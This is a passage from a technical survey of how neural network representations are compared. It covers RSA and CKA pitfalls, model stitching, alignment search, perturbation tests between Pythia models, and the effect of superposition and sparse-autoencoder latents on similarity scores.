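In the either/both network, the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) have the same activations, and (0, 0) and (1, 1) are farthest apart. In the only-X/only-Y network, it is the other way round. If we fill the tables with squared distances, RSA gives a correlation of −1, the lowest possible score, even though the two networks produce the same output for every input. CKA gives 0.2. There is no such choice of representation when a network only has to output one of its inputs, because all simple ways of encoding that input are linear transformations of each other.

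To test this explanation, the researchers repeated the regression with all 16 combinations of the four relevant inputs as predictors, so that any way of encoding those inputs counted towards the hard feature. A large gap remained in networks that had learned both features together, but it disappeared or reversed slightly in networks that had learned the hard feature first. The two causes together therefore seem to explain the gap. However, this analysis requires knowing in advance which inputs matter, and we usually don't know that for a language model or a brain.

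### Which solutions fix the representation

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out exactly how much the hidden activations of a two-layer linear network can change without changing its output. The network turns an input $x$ into hidden activations $h=W_1x$ and then into an output $\hat y=W_2W_1x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ changes the hidden activations but not the output, just as rescaling the users and films changed their cosines but not the predicted ratings.

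Braun and colleagues described all the networks that reach the lowest possible training error, then picked out those that also keep certain quantities small, as measured by the sum of their squared entries.

| Type of solution | What it keeps small | Similarities in the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing further | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | The overall map $W_2W_1$ | Almost arbitrary |
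| Minimum representation-norm | The hidden activations and $W_2$ | Fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight-norm | $W_1$ and $W_2$ | Fixed by the training data |

The hidden activations can be almost arbitrary. One network was built to demonstrate this, and it solves its task perfectly while its hidden activations form the outline of an elephant. In the last two types, the hidden activations can vary only by rotation and reflection, which don't affect RSA or CKA. But these two types generally have different tables of similarities, so two networks that compute the same function can get an imperfect score if one is of each type.

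Noise in the weights favors solutions with a fixed table. Consider a network with a single number at each layer, $\hat y=w_2w_1x$, where the product $w_2w_1$ must be 4. The weights could both be 2, or $w_1$ could be 8 and $w_2$ 0.5. Noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in the input adds an expected squared error of $16\sigma^2$ in both cases, because only the product matters. But if the noise is in the weights and $x=1$, the added error is about

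$$(w_1^2+w_2^2)\,\sigma^2,$$

which is $8\sigma^2$ for the balanced weights and $64.25\sigma^2$ for the unbalanced ones. The solution that best tolerates noise in the weights has $w_1=2$ or $w_1=-2$, which fixes the hidden activation except for its sign. Braun and colleagues prove that in larger linear networks, too, only the minimum representation-norm solutions minimize the expected error under such noise. Robustness to noise in the input doesn't fix the representation, and neither does good performance on new data.

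They also tested a nonlinear network that recognizes handwritten digits. They changed its hidden activations for 1,024 images until the activations formed a picture of two elephants, yet the predicted digit stayed the same for every training image. In another test, they added useless or duplicate units, or rescaled existing ones, without changing the outputs at all. When they then added noise to the weights, the test error of these altered networks rose faster than that of the original.

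The elephant example only proves that such networks exist. Ordinary training from small initial weights produced hidden activations that followed the digit classes, and penalizing large weights, a common practice, should have a similar effect. Lampinen and colleagues' networks are better evidence of what happens in practice, because nobody shaped their hidden layers on purpose.

### Two meanings of "functional similarity"

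Braun and colleagues conclude that similar representations and similar functions can each occur without the other. Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that similar representations imply functional similarity, but not the reverse. The two papers define function differently, so their results don't contradict each other.

Braun and colleagues use "function" to mean what a network outputs, which depends on its own readout $W_2$. If two networks have identical hidden layers, but one outputs whether an animal is a bird and the other whether it can fly, they have the same representation but different functions.

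Almudévar and Ortega instead ask what a perfect readout could get out of each hidden layer. Two representations $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are functionally similar for a task $Y$ if neither contains any information about the right answers that the other lacks:

$$I(Y;Z_2\mid Z_1)=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad I(Y;Z_1\mid Z_2)=0.$$

The first quantity is how much information $Z_2$ adds about $Y$ if we already know $Z_1$. By this definition, the bird network and the flying network are functionally similar for both tasks, since either hidden layer could support either readout. Two representations are *representationally* similar if they contain the same information about the input itself. They then also contain the same information about anything computable from the input, so representational similarity implies functional similarity. The reverse fails for the XOR networks, because both contain all the information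 about XOR but only one distinguishes (0, 1) from (1, 0).

In practice, researchers have to limit which readouts and maps they allow, and allowing more makes representations look more similar. Almudévar and Ortega scored two layers by predicting each from the other and taking the lower share of variance explained. In all 12,459 pairs of layers they compared, from 58 image classifiers, unrestricted linear maps (with a constant added) gave the highest score, rotations with rescaling a lower one, and rotations alone the lowest. In networks without convolutions, CKA and RSA closely tracked the score for rotations with rescaling (R² of 0.94 and 0.91), so using CKA amounts to choosing a rather strict kind of map.

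The experiments also fit the proof. As the representational score approached 1, nearly all pairs became functionally similar, and many pairs with low scores were functionally similar as well. But the proof covers only perfect similarity. In the example with an easy and a hard feature, a linear map from the easy-only network predicts $10/11$ of the two-feature network's variance, and the reverse map predicts all of the easy-only network's variance, so the score is 0.91. But the easy-only network contains no information about the hard feature, so no readout could predict that feature better than chance. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that two networks are functionally similar on a particular task. The experiments were unlikely to reveal this problem because they compared networks trained on the same images and labels.

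### Stitching two networks together

*Model stitching* tests function more directly. Researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small layer, and train only that layer. If the combined network does about as well as the second network alone, the first network's activations contain the information the second network's later layers need.

One successful stitch isn't enough to show that two representations are equivalent. We can always stitch a layer to a later one in the same network, because the layers between them already map one to the other. But the later layer may have discarded information, so a stitch in the other direction can fail. Almudévar and Ortega often found large differences between the two directions.

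Stitching can also succeed between networks that solve a task in different ways. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Smith and colleagues in which networks trained to rely on different visual cues could still be stitched together. The connecting layer usually learns from the correct labels, so it only has to turn the first network's activations for dogs into activations that make the second network answer "dog", whether the first network recognized the dog by its shape or its fur.

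Athanasiadis and colleagues therefore changed the training images. For each image, they started from random noise and adjusted it until the first network represented it almost exactly like the original. They trained the connecting layer on these artificial images, in most versions with the second network's responses as the target, and tested the combined network on ordinary images. If the second network also responds to the artificial images as it does to the originals, the combined network works about as well as before. If the second network relies on other cues, its responses to the artificial images differ and the connecting layer learns the wrong mapping. This method gave much lower similarity for networks that used different cues. It also found that ordinary networks and networks trained to resist adversarial examples (images altered slightly to cause errors) were less alike than earlier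 stitching studies had suggested.

### Replacing only the part that matters

Stitching replaces the second network's whole activation. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, replaces only the part that affects the task. The method learns a rotation for each network that moves the relevant information into the first few dimensions. It then copies those dimensions from one network into the other:

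$$h_{\text{new}}=Q_2^{-1}\big((I-D)\,Q_2h_2+D\,Q_1h_1\big).$$

$Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are the rotations (which may also rescale), and $D$ keeps the first few dimensions and sets the rest to zero. Everything else in the second network's activation $h_2$ stays as it was.

Grant tested this on small networks that read up to 20 items and then had to produce the same number of response tokens. Suppose one network has read three items and another has read five. If both store the count in a way that the rotations can match, copying the relevant dimensions from the first network into the second should make the second produce three response tokens. The rotations also have to work when copying from the second network into the first, and between different inputs to the same network.

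The method worked well between two GRUs (networks that pass a single state vector from one token to the next) that differed only in their random starting weights. It needed about four dimensions, while a stitching layer was almost perfect with only two. Stitching overwrites the whole state, so it only has to produce one workable state for each correct continuation. It can also use parts of the first network's state that the first network itself doesn't use. Success with stitching is therefore weaker evidence that two networks work in the same way.

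Copying the count between a GRU and a transformer mostly failed, and Grant suggests that RSA and CKA overestimate how similar the two networks' hidden states are. The transformer recounts the earlier items at every step, so changing its state at one token has little effect on the rest of its answer. The two networks therefore use their states differently, but both states may still encode the count, in which case the RSA and CKA scores could accurately reflect what the states contain.

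In another comparison, the input embeddings of two GRUs had low RSA scores, although copying between them worked. The low scores were partly due to the formula. They rose almost to the maximum when Grant replaced the rank correlation with an ordinary one.

### Carrying a perturbation from one model to another

Researchers sometimes claim that a map translates one model's activations into another's. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tests such claims on four pairs of layers from Pythia language models of different sizes. For each pair, the researchers fitted a linear map from one model's layer to the other's. They then changed the first model's activation at one position in a text, applied the map to that change, and added the result to the second model's activation at the same position. If the map is right, both models' predictions of the next token should change in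 the same way.

They compared the fitted map with several deliberately bad ones. Here are the median results:

| Map | Variance explained (R²) | CKA | Correlation between effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted map | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Fitted map with a random rotation | −0.96 | 0.61 | −0.01 |
| Fitted on mismatched pairs | −0.04 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Fitted on disjoint text | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.01 |

(A negative R² means that the map predicts worse than always guessing the average.)

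The random rotation ruined the map but left CKA at 0.61, because CKA doesn't use the map. So the result doesn't show that CKA misjudges the overall similarity of two models. As with the rotated *robin* vectors, we can't tell from a high score which directions in the two models correspond.

R² is a better check of a map than CKA, but it still accepts some bad maps. At a threshold of 0.5, CKA accepted 12 of 20 bad maps, R² accepted two, and the perturbation test rejected all of them. The map fitted on disjoint text explained 65% of the variance in held-out activations but transferred no effects. The perturbation test gave similar results for protein models, but it requires both models to have the same output tokens, and the largest language model in the study had only 410 million parameters.

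### What similarity scores still show

Lampinen and colleagues' two-feature networks look similar to the easy-only ones because they share a computation, and the easy feature does affect the output. But two networks can have a high similarity score without sharing everything important. Lampinen and colleagues don't conclude that researchers should stop comparing representations.

They also doubt that a different formula or more interventions would solve the problem. Counting all dimensions equally, regardless of variance, would mostly compare noise, since a network with two outputs can use at most two dimensions of its last hidden layer. Interventions can confirm that a feature matters, but researchers usually use regression or similar methods to choose which features to change, and these methods favor features with high variance. A strong intervention on one feature can also mask the effects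 of others.

### When hard tasks force networks to agree

Separately trained networks often resemble each other, which is surprising if so many representations can serve the same function. One possible reason is that the networks mostly share the easy features. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) suggest another reason, which is that a hard enough task has few solutions. They measure a task's hardness by how many nonlinear units a layer needs to solve it.

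One theorem assumes that two networks' activations match through a linear map at two consecutive layers. A ReLU, a common type of unit, outputs zero until its input becomes positive and then rises linearly, so its response has a kink at zero. If the next layer uses the unit, the kink appears there too, and a linear map can't remove it. The two networks' kinks must therefore coincide, so their units match one to one, apart from scale. If a layer has 100 units and the task requires at least 80, at least 80% of the layer's units must match.

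By a further theorem, if two networks without redundant units match at the last layer, they must also match at the earlier layers. Exceptions are possible, but a network with random weights has zero probability of being one.

The two XOR networks have no redundant units and still represent the inputs differently, but their task specifies the output for only four inputs. If we build both from ReLUs, one can output 1 for the input (0.5, 0.5) and the other 0. A task that also specified the output for that input would rule out at least one of them. Lampinen and colleagues' hard feature is hard in the sense that it is slow to learn, which doesn't necessarily mean that few networks can compute it.

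Raw RSA and CKA scores can be low even when the theorems apply, because two networks can have matching units but different numbers of copies of each. A network with ten copies of a unit for the easy feature and one for the hard feature has the table $10a_ia_j+h_ih_j$ from the earlier example. Its CKA score with a network that has one copy of each is only $11/\sqrt{202}=0.77$, although a linear map turns either representation into the other. Yamins and Nayebi suggest removing such redundancy before comparing networks. They also predict that, in well-trained networks, linear regression will track behavior better than raw RSA or CKA. An earlier study found the opposite, which they attribute to its many untrained and poorly performing networks.

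In transformers, the one-to-one match holds for the neurons in each layer's MLP and, more loosely, for attention heads. Residual streams match only through a linear map, so their individual coordinates don't correspond one-to-one.

How much of this applies to real models depends on two untested assumptions, that the networks are close to minimal and that training does not lead them to the exceptional weights. Yamins and Nayebi point out that larger language models still predict text better, which suggests that they use most of their units. This is indirect evidence for the first assumption. A direct test would remove units from a layer and retrain the model to see how many the task needs.

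## Effects of superposition on comparisons between networks

Two networks can have exactly the same features and still get low RSA and CKA scores, because each may pack the features into its activations differently. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) worked out how much this packing lowers the scores.

### Six features in three dimensions

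Suppose a layer with three dimensions must encode six features of a text: whether it mentions dogs, taxes, football, music, rain or bread. Each feature is 0 if its topic is absent and positive if present. The layer can represent dogs with the direction (1, 0, 0) and taxes with the opposite direction, (−1, 0, 0). It can do the same with football and music along the second dimension, and with rain and bread along the third. The six directions point to the corners of an octahedron.

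A text that mentions dogs at level 0.8 has the activation (0.8, 0, 0). Its dot product is 0.8 with the direction for dogs, −0.8 with the direction for taxes, and 0 with the others. A ReLU turns the −0.8 into 0, which leaves the correct level for all six features. The levels are also correct for a text about dogs and football. But if a text mentions dogs at 0.8 and taxes at 0.3, the activation is (0.5, 0, 0), which gives 0.5 for dogs and 0 for taxes. If each topic independently occurs in 5% of texts, only about 0.7% of texts mention two topics with opposite directions. Superposition therefore works well when features are sparse, meaning that each one is usually absent.

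Small networks learn arrangements like this by themselves, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

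Compressed sensing theory extends this to large layers. If at most $k$ of $n$ features are active at once, a constant multiple of $k\ln(n/k)$ dimensions is enough to recover them exactly, as long as the encoding roughly preserves distances between sparse inputs. For 1,000 features with 8 active at a time, $k\ln(n/k)$ is about 39.

### From feature directions to a similarity score

Liu and colleagues write an activation as $y=Az$, where $z$ lists the levels of the $n$ features and each column of $A$ is one feature's direction. The dot product between the activations for inputs $i$ and $j$ is then

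$$y_i\cdot y_j=z_i^{\top}A^{\top}A\,z_j=z_i^{\top}G\,z_j,\qquad G=A^{\top}A.$$

$G$ is the table of dot products between the feature directions. If these directions all had length 1 and were at right angles, $G$ would be the identity matrix, and the similarity of two inputs would depend only on the features they share. In superposition, similarity also depends on which directions overlap. A text about dogs and a text about taxes share no features, but in the octahedron their cosine is −1 because their feature directions are opposite.

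RSA correlates these dot products between two networks, $a$ and $b$. Liu and colleagues assume that the features are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1, so $z_jz_j^{\top}$ averages to the identity matrix. The average product of the two networks' entries for a pair of inputs is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(z_i^{\top}G_az_j)(z_j^{\top}G_bz_i)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[z_i^{\top}G_aG_bz_i\big]=\operatorname{Tr}(G_aG_b).$$

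$\operatorname{Tr}(G_aG_b)$ is the sum we get by multiplying the two tables entry by entry. Setting $b=a$ gives the variance for one network, so with many inputs the RSA score approaches

$$\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(G_aG_b)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Tr}(G_a^2)\operatorname{Tr}(G_b^2)}},$$

which is the cosine between the two tables, each read as one long list of numbers. Linear CKA approaches the same value.

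Now suppose a second network has the same six features but puts taxes opposite football, music opposite rain, and bread opposite dogs. Both tables have six 1s on the diagonal, but their −1s are in different places. The products of matching entries sum to 6, and the squared entries of each table sum to 12, so the score is $6/12=0.5$. Yet a ReLU can recover the same six features from either network.

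Even the best linear map from one of these networks to the other explains only half of the variance, because recovering the features requires a nonlinear step. Duplicated units also make raw scores too low, but in that case a linear map corrects the scores.

### A thousand shared features and a score of 0.09

To get a number for larger networks, Liu and colleagues filled both encoding matrices with independent random numbers. With $m$ dimensions and entries of variance 1, each diagonal entry of $G$ is about $m$ in both networks, so the $n$ diagonal entries add about $nm^2$ to the sum of products. The other entries, roughly $n^2$ of them, are overlaps between different features. They are unrelated in the two networks, so their products average to 0. But their squares average $m$, which adds about $n^2m$ to the denominator. For normally distributed entries, the exact averages give

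$$\frac{nm^2}{nm(m+n+1)}=\frac{m}{m+n+1}.$$

With 100 dimensions and 1,000 features, the expected score is $100/1101=0.09$, even though the networks share every feature. Simulations with 1,000 sparse features closely matched the theory. Linear regression scores about as low, since 100 dimensions capture only 100 of the 1,000 directions in which the features vary.

Two networks that share fewer features can score higher than two that share more, if they are less compressed. Suppose each network has 1,000 features and the two share a fraction $u$ of them. Only the shared features add to the numerator, so the expected score is $u\,m/(m+1001)$.

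| Dimensions of each network | Features shared | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 0.09 |
| 300 | 70% | 0.16 |

Liu and colleagues found such reversals in simulations with networks of unequal size. They kept one network at three times the compressed-sensing size, $k\ln(n/k)$, and varied the other between one and three times that size. Some pairs that shared only some of their features scored higher than a pair that shared all of them but had a smaller second network.

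The reversal matters for studies that compare models of different sizes. Several have found that larger models have more similar representations, and Liu and colleagues suggest that this may be only because larger models compress their features less. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) offers some support: across 30 representations from text, image and language models, the directions in sparse autoencoders' dictionaries overlapped less when the activations had more dimensions. But larger models could also share more features, and a raw RSA or CKA score can't distinguish the two explanations.

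### Comparing latents in trained models

If superposition lowers the scores, comparing the recovered features should raise them. Liu and colleagues first checked this on artificial data with 1,024 known features. They trained two networks, starting from different random weights, to compress and rebuild the features. The features recovered from one network predicted the other's activations almost perfectly, as long as the layer had enough dimensions. Autoencoders trained only on the activations did somewhat worse, but still much better than a linear map between the raw activations.

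Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so researchers use an autoencoder's latents in their place. Liu and colleagues tested two families of vision models, DINO and CLIP. Their abstract also mentions language models, but their experiments don't include any. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) compares image classifiers that differ only in their random starting weights. One of its measures, soft matching, pairs the units of two networks and averages the correlations within the pairs. Superposition can lower this average because a unit for one feature correlates at only $1/\sqrt3\approx0.58$ with a unit that mixes that feature equally with two others. Bangachev and colleagues used photographs and their captions to count how many of an item's nearest neighbors two models share.

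| Study | Models | Measure | Change with latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | DINO and CLIP | Linear prediction of raw activations | Rose for most pairs |
| Longon and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | Soft matching | Rose in both layers tested |
| Longon and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Soft matching | Fell in a middle layer, rose in a deep one |
| Longon and colleagues | Both classifiers | Linear prediction of raw activations | Generally rose |
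| Longon and colleagues | Both classifiers | Linear prediction of latents | Fell |
| Bangachev and colleagues | Text, image and language models | 10 nearest neighbors | Rose for most pairs |
| Bangachev and colleagues | Text, image and language models | 100 nearest neighbors | Fell |

None of the three papers states an average gain between networks, so the evidence mostly concerns the direction of the change. The result for DINO and CLIP also partly reflects how the autoencoders were trained. Liu and colleagues trained the two autoencoders together to reconstruct both networks' activations from each network's latents, then tested how well one network's latents predicted the other's activations.

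Longon and colleagues trained their autoencoders separately, so the gains in soft matching are better evidence. They suggest that the middle layer of ResNet-50 has less superposition to undo, in which case the autoencoder's errors would outweigh its benefits. Errors in both autoencoders could also explain why latents predicted each other worse than raw activations did. These explanations are reasonable, but they were proposed after Longon and colleagues had seen the results.

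Bangachev and colleagues also trained separate autoencoders. Using them raised agreement most between text models and image models, and much less between language models, which already agreed closely. Some of the gain may come from centering, because an autoencoder subtracts a learned constant before encoding. Simply centering the ordinary representations also raised agreement for nearly all pairs of models.

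The fall for 100 neighbors is harder to reconcile with the theory. Those neighbors are a tenth of each 1,000-item sample, and Bangachev and colleagues conclude that models share mainly the structure among close neighbors. The fall may also be a side effect of sparsity. An item has few or no active latents in common with distant items, so their ranking by similarity is nearly arbitrary, as with cues that shared no responses in free association. The researchers also did not interpret CKA scores for latents, because latents are never negative, which alone biases the scores. The best evidence from language models therefore doesn't test the RSA and CKA formula directly.

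*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained one dictionary for four language models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. Each latent's activations correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models as those of latents from separate dictionaries, which the researchers matched after training. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate ones.

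This shows that one set of latents can describe all four models well. It is weaker evidence that the models learned the same features independently, because the training rewarded latents that worked for every model. Selecting the active latents jointly across models inflates agreement further. SPARC, an older method, had the highest correlations under joint selection, but lower ones than SharedSAE when latents were selected separately for each model.

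### Correlated features and related encodings

The 0.09 depends on 1,000 features that vary equally and independently. If they don't, we can still use the formula for random encodings by replacing $n$ with an effective number of features,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the features' independent directions. If 10 of the 1,000 features have 100 times the variance of the others, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is about 39 and the expected score is 0.71. The score then mainly reflects those ten features, just as the easy feature dominated the scores of networks trained on an easy and a hard one.

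Two networks trained separately on similar data should have somewhat similar tables $G$, because correlations between features influence which ones overlap, as Elhage and colleagues found. Features that never occur together tend to get opposite directions. Those that occur together get directions at right angles if there is room, and neighboring directions if there isn't.

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found the same with real word statistics. They trained small networks to compress records of which of 10,000 words occur in each Wikipedia passage. Under strong compression, or when training penalized large weights, related words clustered together and the months formed a circle. The overlap between *December* and *Christmas* helped the network rebuild both words. A comparison that uses only latent levels discards the information in such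 overlaps.

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) gives a rough idea of how related real encodings are. The researchers matched latents from Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B by when they were active, then used RSA to compare the distances between the latents' directions in the two models. For directions of equal length, this amounts to comparing the off-diagonal entries of the two tables $G$. The RSA score was 0.195 for one pair of middle layers and almost exactly 0 for random matches.

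Even a weak relation like this can raise the expected score a lot. If the overlaps in the random example had a correlation of 0.195 instead of 0, the score would rise from 0.09 to about 0.27. This is only an illustration, because Lan and colleagues typically kept only 20% of the matched pairs, and the two models belong to the same family. But it suggests that 0.09 is much too low for real networks with these dimensions.

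The argument also rests on the assumption that activations are sums of fixed feature directions. Autoencoders rely on it too, so a good reconstruction doesn't prove that their latents are the model's own features. Longon and colleagues acknowledge that their autoencoders may have built new representations instead of recovering existing ones.

Comparing latents can also make networks look more different than they are. Song and colleagues found that separate training runs on the same activations yield partly different latents. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that the latents that differ between runs together still cover similar regions of the activation space, which one-to-one matching would miss. Researchers could estimate the size of this effect by training two autoencoders on one network and using their agreement as a ceiling for comparisons between networks.

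### Agreement between networks and agreement with people

Two networks' latents could match exactly without either network's similarities matching people's judgments. If two image models both gave much higher values to leafy texture than to animals, both would pair the lizard with the fern instead of the dog. Recovering the features removes accidental overlaps between directions, but it doesn't reveal how much weight people give each feature. The latents that Bolik and colleagues compared didn't reproduce people's typicality rankings either.

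Longon and colleagues found that latents matched human brain activity more closely than raw activations did. Latents from ResNet-50 predicted the responses of visual brain areas to photographs 13.9% better, and latents from ViT-B/16 predicted them 3.5% better. But the regression fitted new weights for every small region of the brain, so the gain shows only that useful information is easier to read out linearly from the latents. The people in the scanner were also doing a memory task and never judged which photographs were similar.
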